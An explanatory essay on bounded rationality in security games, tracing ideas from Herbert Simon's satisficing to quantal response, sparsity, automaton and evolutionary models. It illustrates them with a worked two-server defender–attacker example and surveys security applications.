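# Bounded rationality in security games: from Herbert Simon to gestalt, evolutionary and hypergame equilibria

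## Security games and the rationality they assume

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. Security games apply it to protection. In some, a defender with too few guards, patrols or software tools to protect everything chooses what to cover, and an attacker chooses what to hit. In others, several defenders share a risk. Theorists usually solve these games by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. They usually assume that players know the game, calculate perfectly and expect each other to do the same, but real guards and intruders don't meet these assumptions. Since Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s, theorists have developed accounts of bounded rationality, or decision-making limited by information, attention, time or computing power. Security researchers have adopted several equilibrium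 concepts from this work.

Game theorists worked on military problems early on. In *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value*, Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg (1949) looked for the best ways to attack and defend when each side knows the other's capacities but not its choices. They wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research centre funded by the US Air Force. Military agencies were at first the field's main source of money, as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues recount in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994).

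The modern security game is much younger. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, trace its first applications to 2006 and to the problem of dividing security resources among the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. In 2007, a program called ARMOR began randomising checkpoints on the airport's access roads. The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a similar program to schedule its marshals since 2009, and the Coast Guard uses another for harbour patrols. Researchers also apply the same mathematics to computer networks. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, built a working replica of an IT system, fitted a game model to measurements from it, and tested the resulting responses to intruders in the replica.

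### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game consists of players, their strategies, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) defines a two-player security game in which the attacker picks one target from a list and the defender spreads limited resources over the same list. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if it is attacked while guarded and one for each if it is attacked while unguarded. Guarding a target must raise the defender's payoff from an attack there and lower the attacker's. Most models also assume, as Sinha and colleagues explain, that nothing else affects the payoffs, so it makes no difference which other targets had guards. Lou and Vorobeychik study versions with several defenders in *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* and find that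 the defenders often have an incentive to over-protect.

A pure strategy is a single choice, such as covering terminal 3. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and the player picks one at random according to those probabilities. Players rank mixed strategies by expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff given what the others do, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others.

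John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already worked out the theory of two-person zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) extended the idea of equilibrium to games with any finite number of players and any payoffs. He proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. In a two-person zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. Whatever the other side does, the defender can keep the expected loss from rising above this value, and the attacker can keep it from falling below.

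### The two-server example

In one of the smallest security games with a real choice, a defender owns two servers, A and B, and can cover only one. An attacker hits one server without knowing which is covered. If the server is uncovered, the defender loses its value, 4 for A and 1 for B, and the attacker gains the same amount. If it is covered, both sides get 0. The game is therefore zero-sum, and a single table of the defender's losses, which are also the attacker's gains, describes it completely.

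| | Attacker hits A | Attacker hits B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender covers A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender covers B | 4 | 0 |

Neither side can settle on a single target. If the defender always covers A, the attacker hits B. The defender would then prefer to cover B, but the attacker would switch to A, and the defender would follow. The game therefore has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies.

Write p for the chance that the defender covers A, and q for the chance that the attacker hits A. An attack on A succeeds only when the cover is on B, so it earns the attacker 4(1 − p) on average. An attack on B succeeds when the cover is on A, and earns p. The attacker will mix only if the two are equally good:

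4(1 − p) = p, so p = 0.8.

The defender's side works the same way. Covering A lets attacks on B through and costs 1 − q on average; covering B costs 4q. The defender will mix only if

1 − q = 4q, so q = 0.2.

In equilibrium the defender covers A 80% of the time, the attacker attacks A 20% of the time, and the defender's expected loss is 0.8. The attacker takes B in 64% of cases and A in 4%, and finds the target defended in the remaining 32%. A defender who always covered A would lose 1 to an attacker who knew it, and one who chose which target to cover by tossing a fair coin would lose 2 on average.

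For any p and q, the expected loss is 4q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which rearranges to

0.8 − 5(p − 0.8)(q − 0.2).

The expected loss differs from 0.8 only if both sides depart from their equilibrium odds, because otherwise the product is zero. For instance, if the attacker goes for A more than 20% of the time, the defender can reduce the expected loss by raising p above 0.8, but gives up the guarantee that it will be 0.8 whatever the attacker does.

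The attacker mostly leaves server A alone, even though it is the more valuable one. At p = 0.8, the defender's cover offsets A's higher value, because a 20% chance of gaining 4 is worth as much as an 80% chance of gaining 1. The attacker is therefore indifferent between the servers, and q depends on the defender's payoffs. If the attacker hit A half the time, the defender would lose 2 on average by covering B and only 0.5 by covering A. The defender would then always cover A, and attacks there would earn nothing. For the defender to be willing to leave A uncovered sometimes, attacks on A must be a quarter as frequent as attacks on B, since a loss at A is four times as large.

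The same logic applies in the general analysis by Korzhyk and colleagues. In equilibrium, the attacker's probabilities depend on the defender's potential losses, and the defender's probabilities depend on the attacker's potential gains. If the defender lost 9 from a successful attack on A and the attacker still gained only 4, coverage of A would stay at 80% and attacks on it would fall to 10%. An attacker who simply chose the more valuable target would behave quite differently, so the prediction depends heavily on how the attacker reasons about the defender.

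### When the defender commits first

The calculation so far assumes that neither side sees the other's choice, but many attackers can watch before they strike. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the defender commits to a strategy first, and the attacker sees it and responds. The attacker learns the odds that each server is covered, perhaps after weeks of surveillance, but not which one is covered today. An attacker who knew that too would always hit the open server, and a defender who covered A 80% of the time would lose 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 on average, twice the equilibrium loss.

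In the two-server example, the attacker gains nothing from knowing only the defender's probabilities. For any p the defender announces, the attacker takes the larger of 4(1 − p) and p. The defender minimises that larger value by making the two equal, at p = 0.8, and the loss is again 0.8. The same holds in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Because the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, the attack that looks best after surveillance is the one the defender had to guard against anyway. The defender's Nash and Stackelberg strategies therefore coincide with the minimax strategy, which minimises the largest expected loss any attacker could cause. But because a committed defender can no longer react, the attacker need not keep to q = 0.2, and any split between A and B is a best response.

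Commitment can matter when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. Korzhyk and colleagues give a game in which one of the first player's two strategies is better whatever the opponent does. The opponent anticipates that strategy and replies accordingly, which leaves the first player with a payoff of 1. If the first player instead commits publicly to a fair coin toss between the two strategies, the opponent replies differently and the first player earns 2.5. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that, in general, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those in Nash equilibrium.

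Sinha and colleagues work through a case with four targets and two guards in which the defender's best coverage leaves all four targets worth 0 to the attacker. With their payoffs, the defender would lose 0.5 from an attack on the first target and about 4.7 from an attack on the fourth, so the defender's loss depends heavily on how an indifferent attacker chooses. The usual convention is that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Its supporters point out that a tiny shift of coverage would normally make the favourable target strictly the best one. That argument is fair if the attacker optimises exactly, but weaker if the attacker is less precise.

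In many applications, the defender does not need to know whether the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if the defender is free to cover fewer targets than a schedule allows, every Stackelberg strategy, under the same tie rule, is also a Nash strategy. Airport checkpoints meet this condition, but air marshals do not because they have to fly complete tours. The committed defender remains a standard set-up in recent work. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025) derive explicit formulas for it with general numbers of assets and defensive resources in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*.

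### What the players have to know

The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* defines Nash equilibrium by two conditions: each player's action is optimal given that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. To meet these conditions, standard presentations assume that the players share a correct picture of the game, can do the necessary computation, and correctly predict each other's actions.

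Common knowledge of the payoffs is the easiest of these assumptions to doubt, and Korzhyk and colleagues concede that it is at best an approximation. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker chooses without observing the defender's strategy, and so must know the defender's payoffs to work out how likely each target is to be protected. An attacker in a Stackelberg model has observed that strategy and doesn't need the defender's payoffs, although the defender still has to know the attacker's. They suggest that this may be why the deployed systems use Stackelberg models.

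A game with two servers and two equations is easy to solve. But in the game that US researchers developed for screening airline passengers, the defender has more than 10^33 possible strategies, according to Sinha and colleagues. Uncertainty about which of several types of attacker the defender faces, each with different payoffs, adds to the difficulty. Finding the best commitment is then NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

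Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, showed that two players' beliefs about each other's choices form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's beliefs about the coming choice. Theorists had often written that equilibrium requires common knowledge, a much stronger condition in which everyone knows the relevant facts, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

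Their argument fits the two-server example. Let p be the attacker's belief that A has cover, and q the defender's belief that A is the target. These probabilities describe each side's uncertainty about the other, so neither side has to choose at random. Suppose the defender thinks that either server might be hit. Because the defender knows that the attacker is rational and holds belief p, both attacks must have the same expected payoff given p, so 4(1 − p) = p and p = 0.8. The same reasoning from the attacker's side gives q = 0.2. Neither side can be certain of the other's choice. For example, a defender who was sure of an attack on A would cover A. The attacker, knowing this belief and that the defender is rational, would then hit B. The defender knows all this about the attacker, and so could not have been sure of an attack on A.

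Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are stricter for games with three or more players, such as those among several defenders. The players' beliefs must be common knowledge and may differ only because the players have different information. *Pairwise interactive knowledge and Nash equilibrium* replaces these requirements with weaker conditions on pairs of players, which do not require every player to know that the others are rational.

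Knowing another person's beliefs is still difficult. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain. The equivalent in security would be an intruder who has read the defender's threat forecast, which defenders try to prevent. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and players can also happen to reach an equilibrium while knowing very little. Nash's thesis describes another route. Besides interpreting equilibrium as a prediction for rational players, it gives a "mass action" interpretation, in which many people play the game repeatedly and learn from experience which strategies work well. These players need neither full knowledge of the game nor great reasoning ability.

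### Where theories of limited players differ

Theorists who drop the assumption of perfect rationality must decide which limits on players to model. In quantal response equilibrium, players have limited accuracy and choose better options more often, but not always. In gestalt Nash equilibrium, they have limited attention, so each user of a network can attend to only some of the others. Players in a hypergame each have a separate and possibly mistaken picture of the game. Under Berk-Nash equilibrium, players respond optimally to the best-fitting model among those they consider, even if all of those models are wrong. In evolutionary models, players do little reasoning, and successful strategies spread.

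It also matters which side reasons imperfectly. Some models pair a defender who calculates perfectly with an attacker who makes mistakes. In others, the defender makes the mistakes, or both sides do. In the two-server example, an alert defender can bring the expected loss below 0.8 if the attacker makes a mistake, and an alert attacker can raise it above 0.8 if the defender does.

A Nash equilibrium is a point where play can rest, but its definition also doesn't specify how players get there, or whether they do. A defender and an attacker who each react to the other's last move will keep chasing each other between A and B. Their long-run frequencies may settle at 80% and 20%, circle around those numbers or drift away from them, depending on how each side adjusts.

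## How bounded rationality entered game theory

Herbert Simon trained as a political scientist and also worked in economics, psychology and computing. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which he wrote as a consultant to RAND, Simon (1953) proposed a model of choice by organisms with limited computing ability. His 1955 article of the same title developed the idea for economists. It opens with "economic man", the decision-maker of economic theory, who knows the options and their consequences, ranks all outcomes consistently and can calculate which option is best. Simon wanted to replace this figure with one who has only the information and computing power that people really have. He introduced the phrase "bounded rationality" in his 1957 book *Models of Man*.

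### Satisficing

To maximise expected payoff, a person needs to know every possible outcome, its value, and the probability that each option will lead to it. Simon saw no evidence that people facing complex choices make such calculations. He suggested that they often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examine options one at a time, and take the first that leads to a satisfactory outcome. In a 1956 sequel, he called this satisficing.

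Simon tried the method on two chess positions. Eight further moves by each side allow about 10^24 legal continuations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play because he looked only for clearly winning positions.

The aspiration level, a term from psychology, is the border between satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Simon's example is a person selling a house, who has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Suppose one offer arrives each day for three days, each offer is equally likely to be $10,000, $14,000, $18,000 or $26,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the third day.

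The optimal rule comes from working backwards. The third day's offer is worth $17,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept $18,000 or $26,000 and refuse anything less. That makes the position at the start of the second day worth

(18,000 + 26,000)/4 + 17,000/2 = $19,500.

So only $26,000 is good enough on the first day, and the whole plan earns $21,125 on average. In an appendix, Simon derives the general rule that each day's acceptance price should equal the expected price from waiting.

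A satisficer who holds out for $18,000 on the first two days earns $20,750 on average, less than 2% below the optimum. Holding out for only $12,000 earns about $19,190, and taking the first offer earns $17,000. The satisficer needs no probabilities, whereas Simon points out that the optimal seller needs almost complete information about future offers.

Aspirations also rise with experience when satisfactory options are easy to find, and fall when such options are hard to find. In this example, a seller who starts at $20,000 and comes down by $4,000 after a day without a sale will make the optimal choices, though only by luck. A more persistent person may keep the same standard and look for new options instead. Simon also allowed for goals with no common measure. A network operator could set one limit for intrusions and another for downtime, and accept any plan that meets both, without deciding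 how many hours of downtime one intrusion is worth.

Whether a simple rule works well depends on the surroundings, the subject of Simon's 1956 sequel. He imagined an animal that searches for food along branching paths and can see only a few moves ahead. If one point in 10,000 has food, each path divides into ten, and the animal sees three moves ahead, then each move brings about 1,000 new points into view, with a nearly 10% chance that at least one has food. An animal that can go 100 moves without eating will therefore almost never starve, even though it plans no further than the next meal it can see.

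The two-server defender can satisfice too. Suppose the defender will accept any p for which the expected loss is at most 1, whatever the attacker does. The expected loss is 4(1 − p) from an attack on A and p from an attack on B, so any p from 0.75 to 1 is acceptable. A defender who starts at p = 0.5 and raises p in steps of 0.1 will stop at 0.8. One who starts at p = 1, always covering A, will stay there. If the defender insists on a loss of at most 0.8, only p = 0.8 is acceptable. No strategy meets a stricter standard, so the defender must eventually relax it.

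Shalizi, in *O Docta Simplicitas!*, objects that there are as many outcomes as there are satisficing procedures. The two defenders, for example, have the same payoffs and standard but end up with different strategies. Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which people examine options. If the environment fixes the order, as in the house sale, the prediction is definite. Otherwise, an analyst has to find out how the person searches.

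### Economic man or game theory?

Simon's 1955 article is mainly about economics and the theory of organisations. It mentions game-theoretical models as one example of what Simon calls global rationality, and the worst-case rule is one of three classical procedures he wants to simplify. *What Simon Says* (Heukelom, 2007) likewise identifies expected utility theory, the dominant account of rational choice in economics and other social sciences, as the view Simon opposed. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon still complained that prominent economists such as Milton Friedman had placed the study of how people actually decide outside economics. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) is therefore only partly right to describe bounded rationality as Simon's critique of the perfect rationality assumed in classical game theory.

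Simon later criticized game theory more explicitly. In "Theories of Bounded Rationality" (1972), he returned to chess. Because the game is finite, it has a solution in principle, and classical theory adds little beyond that. But nobody can search the roughly 10^120 possible games, so a theory of good play has to explain how players choose moves without doing so. By the end of his career he was harsher, concluding in *Bounded Rationality in Social Science* (Simon, 2000) that the main achievement of formal game theory had been to show that "optimal" has no satisfactory definition when people try to outguess each other.

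That verdict is too strong for the two-server example, in which p = 0.8 limits the expected loss to 0.8 whatever the attacker thinks. It is more reasonable when several defenders interact or when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. Such games can have several equilibria, and a player who follows one may do badly if the others follow a different one.

### A cost of thinking or a different procedure?

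Economists could accept that thinking takes time and effort and still maximise as before, by counting that time and effort among the costs. *Boundedly Rational Decision-Making under Certainty and Uncertainty* (2016) partly interprets satisficing this way, as a rule for when to stop deliberating.

Wolpert, in *Information Theory*, gives this approach a mathematical form. Each player minimises

βE − S,

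where E is the player's expected cost in the game and S is the entropy of the mixed strategy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities. The number β sets how much weight the player gives to doing well. At β = 0 the player picks at random, and as β grows without limit the solutions approach Nash equilibria. Wolpert interprets the entropy term as a cost of computation. The same formula leads to a common version of quantal response equilibrium.

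Simon had considered the cost approach in 1955. He wrote that if people could measure payoffs and search costs in the same units, one could calculate the optimal degree of persistence, but he objected that people generally don't know these costs. He later separated substantive rationality, the quality of the decision, from procedural rationality, the quality of the process that leads to it. A theory of substantive rationality needs only the person's goals and a description of the outside world, while a theory of procedural rationality needs a psychology of the decision-maker. Gigerenzer (2016) sides with Simon in *Towards a Rational Theory of Heuristics*, arguing that a theory of bounded rationality should describe how people actually decide and should cover situations in which nobody can calculate the optimal action.

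The difference affects predictions. If a faster computer reduces the time analysis takes, a defender who weighs that time against the benefit will do more analysis, but a satisficer who is content with the present schedule has no reason to.

Both sides could claim the term "bounded rationality" because it is vague. Barros, in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*, argues that Simon used it mainly as a criticism, that "procedural rationality" better expresses his positive view, and that "bounded rationality" was more successful partly because it is vague. *Forms of Bounded Rationality* traces how later writers redefined the term. Simon conceded that it is hard to say exactly what the theory predicts.

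### The regress objection

Suppose the two-server defender can either toss a coin, with an expected loss of 2, or pay for an analysis that finds p = 0.8 and reduces the expected loss to 0.8. The analysis is worth buying if it costs less than 1.2. But a defender who knows that it will save 1.2 has already solved the game. The defender could estimate the saving instead, but estimating takes thought too, and so does deciding how carefully to estimate. Anyone who tries to think for exactly the right length of time faces an endless series of such decisions, and the later ones may be harder than the original problem.

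Satisficing avoids the first step of this regress. Simon noted that a person who stops at the first satisfactory option doesn't have to estimate whether searching further would be worthwhile. Choosing a good aspiration level would also take thought, but Simon's answer was that experience raises and lowers it. He accepted that a person may have a hierarchy of such mechanisms, with one adjusting another, and asked only that theorists make clear which level they are describing.

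Another reply is that the theorist does the optimising. In one of Wolpert's interpretations, the formula is an outside observer's best estimate of how people will play, given limited knowledge about them, and the players need not solve anything. Or perhaps nobody chooses the rule. Habits that work badly may disappear because the people or firms that have them fail, an idea that evolutionary game theory develops. The regress then ends, but the surviving rule may not be the best one, and it may stop working when the environment changes.

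### The problem of the last round

Game theorists came to bounded rationality largely through puzzles in their own field. In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten published one he called the chain-store paradox. A chain has shops in 20 towns, each with a local competitor. One after another, the competitors decide whether to open a rival shop. If a competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns 1. If the competitor enters, the chain can either share the market, in which case both earn 2, or start a price war, in which case both earn 0.

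In the last town the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it will share the market, and the competitor will enter. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, so the chain will share there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier town, so every competitor enters and the chain earns 40 in total. But a chain that keeps competitors out of the first 17 towns by convincingly threatening to fight can earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Selten found the logic of backward induction faultless, but said that he would follow the deterrence strategy himself and expected other people to do the same.

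Selten's explanation stayed close to Simon. In his account, people can reach a decision by routine, by imagining how events might unfold, or by explicit reasoning, and they don't always follow their reasoning. He answered the regress by proposing that people choose how much thought to give a problem by routine. Unlike most of the game theorists who followed, he included the decision process in his theory.

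The same difficulty arises in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms decide in each of 100 rounds whether to share reports of recent attacks with each other. The row firm's payoff is listed first and the column firm's second.

| | Other firm shares | Other firm withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm withholds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single round, a firm earns more by withholding, whatever the other firm does. Both firms therefore withhold in round 100 and, by backward induction, in every earlier round. Each earns 100, although mutual sharing would have earned them 300.

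The American economist Roy Radner showed in 1980 that a small tolerance for error can change this result. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. Suppose each firm shares until the other withholds, and then withholds for good. The best deviation is to withhold only in round 100, which adds one point to a total of 300, or 0.01 per round. If the firms ignore gains of less than 0.02 per round, sharing throughout is an approximate equilibrium. Radner's own model concerned firms that restrict their output to keep prices high.

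Radner kept Simon's idea that players accept what is good enough. But ε measures the distance from the best possible payoff, so someone has to know that payoff, whereas Simon's aspiration level comes from experience. Allowing a tolerance can also make predictions much less precise. In the two-server example with q = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, every p from 0.75 to 1 gives an approximate equilibrium.

### Cooperation between simple machines

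Simon thought that theorists had learned more from computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma than from their own proofs. Specialists submitted programs, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, usually won. Simon took the theorists' surprise, and the variety of programs they entered, as evidence that the rational strategy was not obvious even to experts. Later models made tit-for-tat rational, but he dismissed most of them as ad hoc responses to the results.

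One line of work from the 1980s explained cooperation by limiting players' memory. In Abraham Neyman's 1985 model, each player has to use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. The strategy described above needs only two states. The machine stays in a "share" state until the other firm withholds, and then moves permanently to a "withhold" state.

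If both firms use this machine for 100 rounds, each earns 300. The only profitable deviation is to share for 99 rounds and withhold in the last, which earns 99 × 3 + 4 = 301. To do that, a machine has to count the rounds. While the other firm keeps sharing, the machine receives the same signal every round, so if it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same loop forever and never reach the state in which it withholds. It therefore needs a new state for every round, 100 in all.

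If a machine with 99 states ever withholds, it must first do so by round 99. It earns 4 in that round and, because the other firm retaliates, at most 1 in the last. Its total is at most 98 × 3 + 4 + 1 = 299, less than the 300 it would have earned by sharing throughout. Mutual sharing is therefore a Nash equilibrium if each firm's machine can have at least 2 states but no more than 99. The firms cooperate because neither can keep track of when the game will end. Limited memory doesn't guarantee this result, since two machines that always withhold are also in equilibrium. Neyman also proved that players with many more states than there are rounds can still come close to full cooperation if they randomise and the game is long enough.

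In a 1986 paper, the Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled players who repeat the game forever and, when payoffs are equal, prefer machines with fewer states, which need less memory. That preference undermines the simple cooperative machine. If both firms always share, neither uses its "withhold" state, so each would prefer a machine without it. But then nothing deters the other from withholding. A threat can last only if the players regularly use the states that carry it out, which rules out many of the outcomes possible when players don't prefer smaller machines.

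Both models use Simon's idea that limits on computation belong in the definition of a player. They leave out his doubts about optimisation, because each player still picks the best available machine, taking full account of the opponent's. Wolpert calls such models insightful but ad hoc.

Rubinstein (1997), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, surveyed the approach and printed a critique by Simon alongside his own reply. According to a review by Friedman (1998), Simon wanted evidence about which models were worth building before theorists built any more, and Rubinstein answered that economic models are meant to clarify how ideas connect, much as models in mathematical logic do. Friedman found Simon's case stronger. He also noted that models of limited players tend to be more complicated than the standard ones, and asked how people with such limits could cope with the added complexity. Rubinstein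 suggested that the limits apply to everyday routines, which people select very carefully. Friedman's doubt about this is the regress objection again, applied to the choice of a machine. He thought it more plausible that people learn their routines or that the routines evolve.

### From the surveys of the 1990s to sparse attention

By the 1990s the field was large enough for surveys, including one by Larry Samuelson in 1996 and another by Robert Aumann in 1997. Aumann, who had encouraged much of the work, covered automata, evolutionary models and small departures from perfect rationality, and found several separate approaches but no unified theory. Sent (2005) argues in *Simplifying Herbert Simon* that mainstream economists misrepresented Simon by using bounded rationality to strengthen the theory he had set out to replace. The automaton models fit that description fairly well, because theorists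 used them to obtain results, such as cooperation in a game with a known end, that they could not obtain by assuming perfectly rational players.

The French economist Xavier Gabaix returned to individual limits in 2014 with a model based on sparsity, the idea that people consider only a few of the many relevant factors. In the model, a person starts from a simple default picture of the world, decides how much attention to pay to each way reality might differ from it, and then takes the best action for the partly corrected picture.

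In the simplest version, attention m runs from 0, which leaves the default unchanged, to 1, which corrects it fully. Let g stand for the importance of a factor: how much it usually varies, multiplied by the square of how strongly the best action responds to it. Ignoring part of the factor causes a loss of g(1 − m)²/2, and attention costs κm. Minimising the sum gives

m = 1 − κ/g if g is greater than κ, and m = 0 otherwise.

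The person ignores minor factors altogether and only partly corrects for the important ones.

Suppose the two-server defender treats the servers as equally valuable by default, at 2.5 each. With attention m, the defender perceives values of 2.5 + 1.5m for A and 2.5 − 1.5m for B. Solving the game with these values gives p = 0.5 + 0.3m. A defender who ignores the difference covers A 50% of the time, and one with full attention covers it 80% of the time. If the difference has an importance of 2κ, then m = 0.5 and the defender covers A 65% of the time. An attacker who knows this will attack A and gain 1.4 on average.

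Gabaix's players, like Simon's, act on a simplified model of the world, but they don't search for options or stop at a satisfactory one. They allocate their attention optimally, so the regress objection applies to them as well. Gabaix answers that people allocate attention by solving a rough approximation of the original problem, which is much easier. The model is only as realistic as the assumption that people know roughly which factors matter.

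### How security researchers took up these ideas

Hammar and colleagues classify security research on bounded rationality by type of game and equilibrium. The table lists the main groups, with their own model in the last row.

| Security problem | Type of game | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Managing shared risk | One-stage game | Gestalt Nash |
| Flying drones past an attacker | Network interdiction game | Stackelberg |
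| Deceiving intruders | Stackelberg game | Stackelberg |
| Protecting power grids | Behavioural game | Nash |
| Securing computer-controlled machinery | Differential game, played in continuous time | Nash |
| Changing a system to confuse attackers | Evolutionary game | Evolutionarily stable |
| Responding to intrusions | Hypergame | Hyper Nash |
| Responding to long-running intrusions | Game with hidden information and wrong models | Berk-Nash |

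Researchers put the limits on rationality in different parts of the model. Some keep a familiar equilibrium and change how players judge the options. The drone study, for example, uses prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses against gains. Gestalt Nash equilibrium applies Gabaix's sparsity to how much attention network users give each other.

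The players in Hammar and colleagues' own game may have wrong models, and they look only a limited number of steps ahead when they revise their strategies, rather like Simon's chess player. But they choose what seems best within that horizon and don't stop at the first satisfactory move. None of the equilibria in the table uses an aspiration level. Security researchers have mostly followed the game theorists, who gave players less information, attention or computing power but still had them optimise within those limits. The classification also leaves out quantal response equilibrium, whose players don't optimise reliably.

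## Players who choose with error or bias

Quantal response equilibrium keeps the targets, payoffs and order of moves from the standard theory and changes only how players choose. Models of limited reasoning and of distorted probabilities do the same. Analysts can therefore use their existing game and add one or two parameters, which they can estimate from people's past choices.

There is also a statistical argument for including error in a model of choice. A standard model gives many choices zero probability, so it is refuted if even one person makes one of them. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, note that people in experiments respond to payoffs, but with a lot of noise, and conclude that a theory should give every choice some probability. The drawback is that these models place all of a player's limits in the act of choosing. An attacker in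 such a model may hit the wrong server by mistake but still knows what both servers are worth.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Rosenthal (1989), in *A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games*, dropped the requirement that players use only best responses. He required only that the probability of using a strategy never fall as its expected payoff rises. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built a more general theory from statistical models of choice. Psychologists had developed such models to explain, for example, why people comparing two lights make more mistakes when the lights are almost equally bright.

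In the theory, a random error disturbs each expected payoff, and the player picks the option that then looks best. The usual assumption about the errors leads to the logit formula. If option i has an expected payoff of u(i), the player chooses it with probability

P(i) = exp(λu(i)) / Σ exp(λu(j)),

where the sum runs over all the options. The number λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 the choice is completely random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. With two options and λ = 1, a player picks the better one 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3. Costly mistakes are therefore rarer than cheap ones. The precision corresponds to β in Wolpert's formula.

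In a quantal response equilibrium, all players choose in this way and correctly expect the others to do so. In the two-server example, covering A instead of B saves the defender 4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1 on average. Hitting A instead of B earns the attacker an extra 4(1 − p) − p = 4 − 5p. The equilibrium therefore has to satisfy two equations at once:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(5q − 1)))

q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(4 − 5p))).

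The solution is easy to compute numerically. At λ = 1, p is about 0.81 and q about 0.49. With A covered that often, the attacker is almost indifferent between the servers and hits each about half the time. Covering A rather than the other server then lowers the defender's expected loss by about 1.44, so the defender covers A about 81% of the time. The defender's overall expected loss is about 0.79.

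| Precision λ | p | q | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| No errors (Nash) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

At λ = 1 the defender behaves almost as in Nash equilibrium, but the attacker goes for A more than twice as often, because an error-prone attacker responds to its own payoffs. If A were worth 8 to the attacker and still 4 to the defender, q would stay at 0.2 in Nash equilibrium, but at λ = 1 it would rise from 0.49 to 0.56. Goeree and colleagues discuss a similar game, in which one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails, and a match on heads pays 10 instead of 2. In Nash equilibrium, this player still chooses heads only half the time. Quantal response equilibrium predicts that the player will choose heads more often, as people do in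 laboratory experiments.

Errors can raise or lower the defender's expected loss. When precision is below about 0.92, the loss is higher than the Nash equilibrium loss of 0.8. Above that precision, the attacker hits A too often and the defender, expecting this, covers A more than 80% of the time, so the loss falls below 0.8.

The errors can also matter when several defenders share a risk. Suppose any one of a group of administrators can fix a fault at a personal cost of 0.2, and everyone gains 0.8 if at least one of them does. With two administrators, each volunteers 75% of the time in the symmetric Nash equilibrium, leaving a 6% chance that nobody does. In larger groups people rely on each other more, and this chance rises towards 25%. But volunteering never lowers a player's payoff by more than 0.2, so players of limited precision will sometimes volunteer even when they expect somebody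 else to. At the precision that Goeree and colleagues use, which comes from experiments, each person volunteers at least about 10% of the time, however large the group. With 50 people, the chance that nobody acts is at most about 0.5%.

The errors have two common interpretations. They may be mistakes in calculating payoffs, perhaps because calculation takes effort. Or they may stand for motives the analyst has left out, such as an intruder's private grudge against the owner of server B. In that case the players can be perfectly rational, and the randomness reflects what others don't know about them. Both interpretations give the same formula, so a good fit doesn't show that attackers make mistakes.

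### Can quantal response fit anything?

By 2004, quantal response equilibrium had matched so many experiments that Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed it as the new benchmark in place of Nash equilibrium. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) examined how much such a good fit proves and showed that, without further restrictions on the errors, the theory can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any finite game, provided that every choice has positive probability. This holds even if the errors for different options must be independent but can have different distributions, or must have the same distribution but can depend on each other.

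In the two-server example, suppose the defender covers A 60% of the time, so an attack on A earns 1.6 on average and an attack on B earns 0.6. Suppose also that the attacker judges A correctly but misjudges B, overestimating its payoff by 2 with probability 0.9 and underestimating it by 18 with probability 0.1. The average error is zero, yet the attacker prefers B 90% of the time. An analyst could choose other numbers to "explain" any other rate of attacks on B just as well.

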